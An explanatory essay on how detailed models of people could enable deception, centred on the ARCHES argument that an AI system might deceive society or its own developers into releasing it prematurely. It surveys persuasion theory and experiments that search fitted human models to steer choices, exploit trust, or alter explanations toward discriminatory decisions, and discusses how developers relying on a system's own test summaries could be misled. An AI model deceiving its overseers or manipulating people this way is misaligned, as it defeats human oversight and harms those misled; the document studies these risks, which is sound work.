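# Using detailed models of people to deceive them, and the risk of releasing a deceptive AI system too early

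## What the worry is and where it was stated

A human model is any representation, in a program or inside an AI system, that predicts what a person believes, wants or does. Streaming services, advertisers and political campaigns use human models to choose what to show people, and AI researchers build them so that machines can infer what their users want. The same predictions could also help mislead the people they describe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) raises an extreme version of this worry, that an AI system might use detailed models of people to deceive a whole society, or to deceive its own developers into releasing it too early.

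Netflix provides an everyday example by choosing which picture represents each title separately for each subscriber. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, by Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues, explains that the company's software has up to a few dozen pictures per title to choose from. It uses what the subscriber has watched, along with details such as country, language, device and time of day, to estimate how likely the subscriber is to press play for each picture, and it shows the one with the highest estimate. Someone who watches many romances might see *Good Will Hunting* represented by Matt Damon and Minnie Driver, while someone who prefers comedies might see Robin Williams. To learn which picture suits whom, Netflix shows some pictures at random and records what subscribers do next.

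*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the software, which recalculates its choices daily for the 500 or so titles that each profile is most likely to see. The older software identified a picture only by a number, so it had little information about a new one. The newer software encodes what the picture shows, so it can estimate a subscriber's response to a picture that nobody has yet seen. The fidelity of a human model is how closely its predictions match the real person's responses, and anyone who wants to find a new way of influencing a person needs fidelity on things that person has never encountered. In a live test, the new artwork model brought a modest commercial gain, raising Netflix's main discovery measure by 0.127 per cent over the personalised models it replaced.

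Netflix subscribers have sometimes objected to the pictures chosen for them. *The pitfalls of online personalization* (Axios, 2018) reported that in October 2018 users posted screenshots in which the comedy *Like Father*, starring the white actors Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, was advertised with a picture of two Black supporting actors. *Netflix angers black subscribers with targeted posters* (Shepherd, 2018) reported that some subscribers saw Chiwetel Ejiofor, who has a minor role, on the poster for *Love Actually*. Netflix replied that its software used viewing behaviour, not race. That may well be true, but the complaint still holds, because software that selects only for the picture most likely to get a play can select a misleading one without anyone having decided to mislead.

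### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Whether the *Love Actually* poster was deceptive depends on how deception is defined, and the literature has no agreed definition. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that definitions of persuasion and deception vary between authors, and that many rely on intention and belief, which are awkward to apply to a language model.

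Persuasion, the broadest of the terms, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. It includes a doctor's good advice and a swindler's pitch.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition follows *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception that AI systems have learned. The survey adds that the false beliefs must arise systematically, a qualifier it concedes is subjective. It also holds that philosophical disputes about whether machines have beliefs and goals should not delay work on the falsehoods they cause. By the survey's standard, a poster that regularly led viewers to expect a different film would be deceptive, because the software chose it to get plays. Netflix partly guards against this when it trains the model by considering the quality of the viewing that followed,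 so a picture gets little credit for drawing people into a film they soon abandon.

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their reasoning, whether or not it leaves them with a false belief. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2011, alleges a case of it in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), a set of written answers to a US Senate subcommittee. Wynn-Williams says the company used posts, photographs, private conversations and other activity to work out when teenagers were emotionally fragile, then sold advertisers access to them. If this one former employee's account is right, the advertisements could still have been entirely accurate. The harm would lie in their timing, because the company would have used its models of teenagers to identify when they were least able to weigh what the advertisements offered.

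Critch and Krueger raised a worry about deception in which a human model supplies the content. Human models and deception can also occur separately. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists in the 2026 US midterm campaign used a product called Aaru, which uses AI agents in place of a pool of voters to predict how those voters will respond to a campaign advertisement. Strategists can test an honest advertisement this way as easily as a dishonest one. The same article describes a deepfake, a fabricated video, in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff never said it, and making the video required no model of any viewer.

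Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, distinguishes people who use language models to deceive others, for instance by spreading political misinformation, from future AI agents that might deceive people for their own ends. In the first case, a person supplies the goal and uses the human model as a tool. In the second, the goal results from the system's training or instructions, and possibly no human knows about the deception. Saying that a system has its "own ends" need not imply that it wants anything. Critch and Krueger point out that a selection process that happened to favour systems that conceal their abilities would also produce concealment, and they regard attributing intention to the system as optional.

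### The argument of 2020

Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger, then at the University of Montreal, wrote their report for AI researchers who wanted to know how their work might relate to human extinction. The report describes the hoped-for benefits and possible harms of twenty-nine research directions. It presents the harms as outcomes to avoid, not as forecasts. The argument about deception appears under the seventh direction, human belief inference, which means working out what a person believes about the world from what they say and do.

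In the hospital story that introduces the idea, a doctor named Alice prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it. Her intern, Bob, sensibly infers that she does not know about the allergy, so he asks her about it. If he assumed that everything Alice believes is correct, he would have to conclude either that the allergy has gone or that she wants to hurt the patient. By modeling her beliefs, he can work out which piece of information would change her mind.

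An intern who wished the patient harm could use the same understanding to make sure that the information never reached her. The argument is that whoever has a good enough model of a person can predict what that person will believe after seeing or hearing a given thing, and can therefore choose a belief, true or false, and look for what would produce it. Critch and Krueger call this "reverse-engineering what they would need to see or hear".

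Their argument depends on the model being "sufficiently detailed", but they set no threshold and don't measure how close any existing model came to one. Netflix's software predicts a single act, pressing play, in response to a short list of pictures its designers supplied. To find the words that would convince a particular engineer that a particular machine is safe, a model would have to predict far more, from far more varied inputs. The argument establishes that modelling people could in principle lead to deception, but experiments are needed to show how close present systems are to doing this.

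### Two ways it could end in catastrophe

Critch and Krueger introduced the term "prepotent AI" to describe what such deception could lead to. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through agriculture and industry, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. Nudging the change in a different direction does not count as stopping it. A system would not need general intelligence to be prepotent. Critch and Krueger name three narrower abilities that could be enough: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, copying itself faster than people can respond, and what they call social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

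A prepotent AI deployment event is the moment when people lose the ability to stop an AI system. Developers may release a system that is already prepotent, or a system already in use may become prepotent later. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned when its effects would make humans unable to survive. They think this result is likely unless people take great care, because human bodies tolerate only a small range of the conditions in which machines can operate.

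They then sort the ways in which such a system might come into use according to what its developers knew. Two of their categories bear directly on deception:

- Unrecognised prepotence, their type 1b, covers cases in which the developers did not realise how powerful the system was or would become.
- Unrecognised misalignment, their type 1c, covers cases in which the developers knew or suspected that the system was prepotent and wrongly believed it to be safe.

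The first mistake makes a fatal outcome more likely even if the developers were careful, because they will have designed their precautions for a weaker machine.

The passage on belief inference contains two scenarios. In the first, which may be called mass deception, an AI system becomes able to deceive all of human society. It could gain power by deceiving people into handing over what they control, even if it could not build anything or out-research anyone. As evidence that words alone can do damage on this scale, Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the influential language of one man at a time of geopolitical unrest. The comparison shows that persuasion can help bring about a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that deception alone could make a system prepotent, since that man also had a party, a police force and an army, and other nations eventually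 stopped him.

In the second scenario, narrow deception, the system is already prepotent by some other means and can deceive only a small number of people. It deceives its creators, who deploy it prematurely, before they have recognised its power or its faults. Critch and Krueger therefore say that mass deception would worsen every route to catastrophe on their list, whereas narrow deception would add to types 1b and 1c in particular.

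Deceiving a society also takes different skills from deceiving developers. A system that sought to deceive a society would have to mislead enormous numbers of people who can compare notes, and keep misleading them as its power grew, whereas one that sought only its own release would have to mislead a handful of people, perhaps once. Those few would be harder to fool, because they are experts who are looking for faults and can inspect and rerun the system. But Critch and Krueger observe elsewhere in the report that nobody would like to run the experiment of releasing a system to see whether it overthrows society. The developers must therefore judge from indirect signs, and a system with a good model of them might be able to predict which signs would reassure them.

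Neither risk type covers the case where developers know a system is dangerous but release it anyway because morally confusing arguments have persuaded them. Critch and Krueger classify this as voluntary deployment, and they allow that an AI system might have made the arguments.

### Why they wanted human models all the same

After setting out these dangers, Critch and Krueger called research on human beliefs "dual use" and listed several kinds of safety work that depend on it. They did not recommend that researchers avoid it.

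The main one is preference learning, the attempt to have a machine find out what people want instead of relying on them to spell it out. Critch and Krueger describe the problem with a small equation. Let B be the process that turns a person's preferences p into behaviour. An observer who sees behaviour b has to find the preferences for which

B(p) = b.

But B also depends on what the person believes, remembers and notices. If a machine solved the equation without including Alice's ignorance of the allergy in B, it would conclude that she wanted to poison her patient. Such a machine would mistake people's errors for their wishes, and the more capable it was, the more harm it could do by carrying out those supposed wishes.

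Human models could also help people deliberate. A system that helps someone think through a hard decision has to know roughly what that person already believes and what they are likely to overlook. Critch and Krueger had in mind decisions such as assessing other AI systems, where better-guided overseers would be less likely to miss that a system is powerful or misaligned.

Deference means leaving certain decisions to people even when the machine estimates that they are wrong. One possible rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the machine to be correct. Another is to defer whenever the person will later think the machine should have deferred. The two rules give different results when someone is mistaken but still wants to make the decision, perhaps as a policy of keeping humans in control. To apply either rule, the machine has to estimate what the person believes.

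Researchers have since pursued this programme. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, so that the system can correct for their misunderstandings and learn more accurately from their feedback. But a model of what evaluators misunderstand can also be used to predict what they will fail to catch, which is the knowledge that narrow deception requires.

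Preference learning is supposed to reduce unrecognised misalignment, and help with deliberation is supposed to reduce both that and unrecognised prepotence. Deception of the developers would increase both. Critch and Krueger therefore made it a condition that technology for modelling people must, on net, reduce existential risk. They wrote that the problems would have to be averted "somehow", but did not say how. In discussing a related direction, models of human cognition in general, they mentioned that an independent tester might keep some human models back for use in safety tests, but they gave no method for weighing the benefits against the dangers and no estimate of either.

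## From predicting a person to choosing what they see: the theory

To use a human model for deception, a system has to turn predictions into a choice. The model estimates how likely a person is to accept a claim after each message they might receive, and the system sends the message with the highest estimate. Written out, the task is to

choose m from M to maximise P(the person believes c | m, h).

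The claim is c, and M is the set of messages the system could send. A message means anything the person sees or hears, including a chart, a test result or a picture. The letter h stands for the model's information about the person, such as their past choices or writing, and P is the model's estimate, which may be wrong.

The formula works the same way whether c is true or false, so an honest persuader would have to restrict it, for instance by removing from M every message that is false or omits something the person would want to know. A system also doesn't have to carry out the search explicitly. Training that rewards what human graders approve of could teach it to predict what graders will believe instead of what is true, which AI researchers call the human simulator problem.

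Usually M is far too large for a system to try every message. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) instead use calculus to compute how a small change in an agent's behaviour would alter what other players believe several moves later, then adjust the behaviour to raise the agent's expected reward. They tested this method on games such as Avalon, in which players conceal which side they are on. The agents were rewarded only for doing well in the game, not for deceiving anyone, but the method can lead an agent to hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies. It outperformed an earlier method that rewarded deception directly. The other players were also AI agents, and the method assumes that they update their beliefs by a known rule, which nobody can assume of people.

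### Working out beliefs from behaviour

Before it can predict how a message will change someone's beliefs, a system needs to know what they believe already. People often don't say, but their actions give clues. The usual method is to consider which combinations of beliefs and desires would make the actions sensible, and how common each combination is:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) is proportional to P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires).

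In the example of Alice, the doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, suppose her intern thinks beforehand that there is a 5 per cent chance that she doesn't know about the allergy, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that she knows and wants to harm the patient. Suppose also that an ignorant or malicious doctor would prescribe penicillin nine times in ten, and an informed, well-meaning one only once in a thousand, by a slip. After seeing the prescription, the intern should think it about 98 per cent likely that Alice doesn't know, 2 per cent likely that she made a slip and 0.2 per cent likely that she means harm. If he had also seen her reading the allergy chart that morning, he should think ignorance much less likely and malice more likely.

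Critch and Krueger suggest automating this by treating the person as someone solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing actions step by step while seeing only part of the situation. A system could then work backwards from the person's actions to infer what they believed at the start, how they think their actions affect the world, and what they want. Their evidence in 2020 was thin. They cite 2011 work by Baker and colleagues suggesting that people interpret one another in roughly this way, and a twelve-participant user study by Reddy and colleagues from 2018.

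All of this would be useful to a deceiver. A message that contradicts a firm belief will probably fail, but one that fits a mistaken idea of how a machine works might succeed without containing any false statements.

### What fidelity is worth

A simple statistical example gives a sense of how much a better model is worth. Suppose a system has n messages that would each change a person's belief in c by a different amount. The true effects have standard deviation s, and the model's predictions correlate r with them, so that r = 0 means the predictions are useless and r = 1 means they are perfect. By sending the message with the highest prediction, the system gains on average about

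r × s × e(n)

compared with sending one at random. Here e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. The top prediction lies e(n) standard deviations above the average prediction, and a correlation of r means that the message's true effect lies, on average, only r times as far above the average effect.

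If s is 5 percentage points of belief, the average gains are:

| Correlation of predictions with true effects | Best of 100 messages | Best of 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| r = 0.8 | 10 points | 13 points |

Searching ten times as many messages increases the gain by less than a third, whereas quadrupling the correlation quadruples the gain. A system with r = 0.2 would have to search more than 10²² messages to gain the 10 points that a system with r = 0.8 gains by searching 100.

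These figures illustrate the relationship and do not describe any real system. They assume that effects and predictions both follow bell curves, that the model predicts the effects of outlandish messages as accurately as those of ordinary ones, and that the messages are independent. A thousand rewordings of one sentence would count as far fewer than a thousand independent messages.

The last assumption is the least safe. A message can rank first because it would work well or because the model overrates it, and a longer search finds more messages of both kinds. If each prediction is the true effect plus a random error, then at r = 0.2 the top-ranked of 100 messages has a predicted gain of 63 points and a real gain of 2.5. At r = 0.8, the predicted gain is about 16 points and the real gain is about 10.

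A careful deceiver could discount its predictions to allow for this, but allowing for a fall in r would be harder. Suppose that to get from 100 messages to 1,000, it has to include some unlike anything in the model's training data, and r drops from 0.8 to 0.5 as a result. The gain falls from 10 points to 8, even though the system has searched ten times as many messages. Planning a whole conversation adds to the difficulty, because errors carry over from one step to the next. Sane and colleagues derive limits on how fast such errors can grow in their games, and find a trade-off between looking further ahead and keeping the predicted beliefs accurate.

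### What a rational judge will believe

Even a perfect model of a person is of little use if that person is hard to influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far a sender can influence someone who reasons flawlessly. Their target is a Bayesian, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and she knows that the sender chose the evidence to influence her.

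In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result.

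A perfectly accurate investigation would lead the judge to convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

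When the result points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. The prosecutor gets as many convictions as possible by making the evidence just strong enough for the judge to convict.

Half of those convictions are wrong, yet the judge has reasoned correctly. She thinks each person she convicts has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and half of them are. Across all 100 defendants, her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 50 per cent plus 0.4 × 0 per cent, or 30 per cent, which is the true share. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a Bayesian can produce any spread of beliefs, as long as their average equals the belief she started with. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, though, because she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right,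 as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

A stricter rule applies to false claims. Azrieli and Das (2025) point out in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a Bayesian's average belief in a false claim cannot rise, however many messages she receives. Among the innocent defendants, the judge's belief in guilt starts at 30 per cent and falls to an average of 21 per cent. The prosecutor succeeds by raising the judge's belief in guilt for some of these defendants and lowering it for the rest.

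The rules of probability also limit how often a false claim can succeed. If a Bayesian begins with belief p in a claim, and acts on it only once her belief reaches q, then a false claim can get her to act at most

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

of the time. For the judge this comes to three in seven, the rate that the prosecutor achieves. For a team of rational engineers who thought a system 50 per cent likely to be safe and would release it only at 95 per cent, the chance of releasing an unsafe system would be at most about 5 per cent. If they had begun at 80 per cent, it could be as high as 21 per cent, so trusting a system before seeing the evidence makes them much easier to mislead.

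A model of the person being persuaded helps even if that person is rational, because rational people differ in what it takes to convince them. Suppose half of all judges convict if they think guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, and the other half only if they think it at least 75 per cent likely. A prosecutor who can't tell which kind he faces does best by always aiming for 75 per cent, and wins 40 per cent of his cases. If he can tell, he wins 60 per cent of his cases before the lenient judges and 40 per cent before the strict ones, or 50 per cent overall.

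In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study a sender who can learn about the target from a simulation. Before choosing a strategy, the sender can ask the simulation a limited number of questions. Each question describes a message and the strategy behind it, and the sender learns whether the target would act. They show how to choose the questions efficiently, and that more precise knowledge of the target raises the sender's expected success. This setup is close to the search that Critch and Krueger describe, except that the target still knows the sender's strategy and draws the right conclusions from it.

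### People who misjudge the sender or reason imperfectly

The judge's beliefs are right on average only because she knows how the prosecutor investigates. If she wrongly thought his methods never pointed to an innocent person, she would be certain of guilt in all 60 cases, and her average belief in guilt would be 60 per cent, twice the true share. Systematic deception, in which the errors do not cancel out, therefore works only on a target who misjudges the sender or reasons imperfectly.

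Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* models people who misjudge a sender because they have only a coarse idea of the sender's strategy. Such a person might know how often someone lies overall without knowing when, and might take a run of honest behaviour as a sign of honest character. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019) examined this kind of mistake in the laboratory. Each sender played the same receiver for twenty rounds, and some senders told the truth until the most important round and then lied. Their play did not match what theory predicts for fully rational players. A developer could likewise misjudge an AI system by taking its honest reports on small matters throughout testing as a sign of honest character.

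Some forms of imperfect reasoning protect people, such as giving new evidence less than its full weight. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) represent this with a number, here called w, which is the fraction of the way the person moves from their old belief towards the belief a Bayesian would reach. In one of their examples, the person starts at 25 per cent, acts once their belief reaches 60 per cent, and has w = 0.7. The sender then needs evidence strong enough to move a Bayesian to 75 per cent, and can produce it a third of the time.

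A sender who misjudges w may succeed less often or not at all. By the same formula, a sender who guesses w = 0.5 uses stronger evidence than necessary and succeeds 26 per cent of the time. One who guesses w = 1 uses evidence that leaves the person at 49.5 per cent, and never succeeds. If w is below about 0.47, no evidence is enough. Pan and colleagues show that a sender who deals with the same person repeatedly can learn w with little loss by starting with strong evidence and weakening it in small steps until the person stops acting. A sender with only one chance must estimate w correctly beforehand.

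Underweighting evidence also gives senders a reason to repeat themselves, which would be pointless with a Bayesian. Azrieli and Das consider someone who starts at 50 per cent and, with each message, moves only halfway to the belief the evidence supports. The sender reveals the truth once. If the claim is false, the sender stops there, leaving the person at 25 per cent instead of zero. If the claim is true, the sender repeats it until the person is nearly certain. The person's average belief across the two cases approaches 62.5 per cent, although the claim is true only half the time and the sender never lies. But when the claim is false, no sequence of messages can raise this person's average belief above 50 per cent.

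Treating connected sources as independent is much more dangerous. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a person hears about it from three sources, each of which is right two times in three. If two disagree with the third, the person sides with the majority and is 67 per cent confident. But one sender controls all three sources, and has all of them tell the truth half the time and only one of them the other half. Each source is still right two times in three, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong, but the majority is wrong half the time.

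Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin use this example in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* to show how the danger grows with the number of sources. With one source, the sender can mislead the person a third of the time, and with ten, two thirds of the time. With enough sources, the sender can make the person believe almost anything, almost every time. They call this a worst case because it assumes that the person never suspects the sources are connected and that the sender can have as many sources as it likes.

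A sender can also leave the evidence alone and offer a new explanation of it. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), people accept whichever explanation best fits the facts they already have. This limits the sender, because explanations that fit better make the facts less surprising and so tend to change beliefs less. Competition between senders therefore tends to cancel out the influence of the facts. A sender with several listeners does better by telling each of them something different in private, and models of individuals would be most useful for this.

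To exploit such habits, a system would have to be trained on them or told about them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models imitate several kinds of imperfect reasoner, each defined by an equation. One of the equations is

new belief is proportional to (strength of evidence)^β × (old belief)^α,

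where a β below 1 means that the person reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means that they give too little weight to what they knew before. The games used transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with one model as the prosecution and another as the court. Small models that had practised on a variety of reasoners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that had practised only on Bayesians. Those were the beliefs of simulated courts, so the result is evidence that varied practice helps, but not that it would help as much against people.

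### Does the argument hold for "any" detailed model?

Critch and Krueger make their claim about "any sufficiently detailed model of a human person". If "sufficiently detailed" means detailed enough to find a convincing falsehood, the claim is true by definition. If it means detailed enough to predict the person accurately, the claim needs four further premises:

- The model's predictions hold for inputs the person has never met.
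- A message exists that would convince the person.
- The deceiver controls what the person sees.
- The person does not check with others.

A model can predict everyday behaviour well and still be wrong about unfamiliar messages, which an intensive search tends to select. The chosen message might then have no effect or make the person suspicious. Netflix can correct a bad prediction by watching what subscribers do next, but a system trying to deceive its developers might not get a second attempt. Only tests on people can establish how well the results of searching a model carry over to them. Dezfouli and colleagues have run some of these tests using simple repeated choices.

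An accurate model of a person also doesn't guarantee that there is a message that would deceive them. A perfect model of someone who gives evidence too little weight might correctly predict that no message will bring them to act, and a perfect model of a cautious Bayesian would predict a low chance of success for any false claim. The search would still return the best message, but it might have only a 2 per cent chance of working. Convincing falsehoods are easier to find when people can't check the claim directly, as with the claim that an untested AI system would be safe in use.

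The prosecutor succeeds because he controls the investigation. If the judge could order one herself, she would choose a perfectly accurate one and convict only the guilty 30 per cent. A deceiver that controls only part of what a person sees has to choose a message that works alongside whatever else they learn. A message that would have convinced them on its own may fail once they see a contrary test result. Developers can order their own tests, which gives them some of the power the judge lacks. They would lose part of that power if they relied on the system to run the tests or summarise the results.

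Talking to others can expose a deceiver who has told different people different things. It also tends to make people more cautious about new information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, find that in many kinds of network, exchanging explanations leaves people's beliefs closer to where they started. That protects a group whose original beliefs were sound, but it can also preserve a mistaken belief that a system is safe. Consulting colleagues offers little protection if they all got their information from the same place. For example, three engineers may reassure one another even though all they have read is the same system's account of its own tests.

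## Experiments that fit a model of human choices and then search it

Several research groups have tested whether inputs found by searching a human model also work on real people. They record how people behave in a task, fit a human model to the records, and have a computer search for inputs that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Then they try those inputs on people whose behaviour was not used to fit the model.

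### Steering people between two squares

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began with a game in which the player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face shows whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, a hidden program sets whether each square will give a reward, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. Within that limit, the program is designed to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

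Dezfouli and colleagues built the human model from the records of 484 people who had played the game without such a program. They trained a recurrent neural network on these records, which is a program that learns from examples and keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After each pick, the network updated its summary and estimated how likely the player was to choose each square next. The network was tiny, with a memory of only ten units, according to the paper's supplement.

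They then trained the hidden program by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The program played against the network and scored a point whenever the network chose the target. Training took far more games than volunteers could have played, so they used the network in place of people.

Finally, 157 new people played against the trained program on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. During each game, the network updated its summary with the person's actual picks, and the program used the summary to place the next rewards. On average, these players chose the target 70 per cent of the time. Since both squares held the same number of rewards, one might have expected 50 per cent.

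In simulated games, the program began by putting rewards on the target, pick after pick. Once the network had settled on the target, the program assigned rewards to the other square when the network was unlikely to choose it. It also rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later, and added more whenever the network strayed from the target. In one game, the network tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the program put a reward on the other square at that point.

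Every face the players saw was accurate. If the program misled them, it did so by controlling which rewards they came across. Players might well have wrongly concluded that the target square held more rewards, but the experiment measured their choices rather than their beliefs.

### Why people were harder to steer than the model

The program achieved 76.4 per cent against the network itself, 26.4 points above an even split. People moved 20 points from an even split, about three quarters of the effect the model predicted.

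Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the records may have differed from those who took the test. They also note that the network learned from ordinary play, whereas a program trained to exploit it may push it into unusual situations, where it predicts poorly. As the fidelity calculation in the previous section showed, a search tends to select whatever the model overrates. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem, and they propose repeating the cycle by testing the program on people, refitting the network to the results and searching again.

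A trial run with artificial players produced almost no gap. These players followed Q-learning, a simple rule that adjusts the estimated value of each option after every result. The researchers fitted a network to the choices of 1,000 Q-learners and trained a program against it. The program got the network to choose the target 73.8 per cent of the time, and real Q-learners 73.4 per cent. The network had been fitted to the same kind of player that the program later faced, and those players behaved regularly enough for a small network to capture. People differ from Q-learners in both respects, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap with people.

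The programs' influence depended heavily on having the right model. Each lost most of its influence when it faced a kind of player it had not trained on. The program trained on the human model reached only 55.2 per cent against Q-learners, and the program trained on Q-learners reached 58.1 per cent against the human model.

People can also be led to choose the target about 70 per cent of the time without a fitted model. *Behind RaCaS* is an account by one of the winners of an academic competition that used the same kind of game, with 100 picks and 25 rewards on each side. The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people in total. The winning entry was based on a hunch that people like patterns they can predict. It rewarded the target at regular, gradually widening intervals, and made the pattern less predictable whenever the player strayed. Players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the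 time. The team's best fixed schedule, which ignored what the player did, achieved about 64 per cent.

The competition and the experiment used different groups of people, so their results can't be compared fairly. They do suggest that in a game this simple, a good psychological idea can work about as well as searching a fitted model. The search has the advantage of needing no such idea, and Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to two quite different games.

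### Provoking mistakes and exploiting trust

One of these games tests whether people can stop themselves from acting. Over 350 trials, players press the space bar at a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back at a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The program could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about the individual player. It trained against a network fitted to data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order.

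Those people had made more mistakes on the rare symbol as the game went on, so the program put more of the rare symbols late in the game. It still spread them out, because a cluster at the end would probably have kept players alert. The 139 new people who played this version made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The increase is modest, but the program could change only the order of the symbols.

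In the other game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the program played the trustee. The researchers fitted the human model to the choices of 232 people whose trustee repaid random amounts, then trained two versions of the program against that model.

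The first version aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at the start, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Of the three games, this one comes closest to deception, because the program profited from the false belief of investors who took the early repayments as a sign of a fair partner. The program found this strategy on its own by searching for what made the human model invest.

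The second version was designed to leave both sides with equal earnings. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third of that leaves each of them with 20. But if the investor sends less than 5, the investor earns more than the trustee even when the trustee returns nothing. The program therefore had to get people to invest more before it could equalize earnings, and it too began with generous repayments. With 155 new people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking version. The two versions used the same human model and began similarly, so an investor could not easily have told them apart in the early rounds.

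Averages can hide how unevenly such methods work. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) compares two programs that played a competitive bidding game against people. Both learned from about 104,000 decisions by human players. One imitated typical play, while the other gave extra weight to decisions that had led to above-average earnings. Over 30 rounds, the second program earned an average of 171 points and the imitator lost an average of 12. But the median result was a loss for both, of 85 points for the second program and 102 for the imitator, so the large difference in averages must have come from a minority of very profitable games. The second program learned directly which moves had earned more and did not search a model of human choices, but averages can mislead in the same way for programs that do.

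### Helping groups to cooperate

Other researchers have used the method for openly benevolent purposes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a planner gives four players money from a shared pool. Each player decides how much to return, and the returned money grows by 40 per cent. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out.

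The researchers collected several hundred games played under various hand-designed rules for sharing out the money. They fitted networks to these games to create virtual players, then trained a planner to maximise the total the virtual players took home. When 40 new groups of people played under this planner, they took home about 150 per cent more than groups under the best of the hand-designed rules, and shared it more equally. The planner often cut off players who gave nothing back, but only briefly.

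Koster and colleagues found that the virtual players behaved almost exactly like the real ones, unlike the network in the game with two squares. The varied records probably helped, because the virtual players had learned how people respond to many different rules. Anyone who can run many different experiments on people can therefore expect to build models that stay more accurate when searched, whatever the purpose.

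Two other projects also trained a program on simulated players and then tested it on people. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a search for a way of sharing money that players would vote for. The researchers first checked their simulated players against 384 people whose play had not been used in the training. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner to recommend which members of a group should be connected. In groups that received its recommendations, 77.7 per cent of choices were cooperative at the end, against 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed connections.

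### Altering an AI system's explanations

In these games, the programs controlled rewards and money. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed only what people read. Participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an AI system, which recommended an answer and explained it by scoring each piece of information. A score might show, for example, that someone's level of education counted strongly towards a prediction of high income.

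Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to ordinary explanations and to explanations with randomly hidden or exaggerated scores. For each of four tasks, they fitted a small neural network that predicted a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted 65 to 79 per cent of decisions correctly. The researchers then searched for the scores that, according to the network, made a chosen decision most likely. They kept the recommendation the same, and the new scores still had to support it on balance. They needed no access to the AI system that had made the recommendation.

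In one version, Li and Yin searched for explanations that would lead people to make discriminatory decisions, judging that men had high incomes and women did not, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the other, they searched for explanations that would lead people to the best available estimate of the right answer, which combined people's independent judgements with the AI system's. They then showed the altered explanations to new people, in groups of 46 to 92 per task, and compared their decisions with those of people who saw ordinary explanations.

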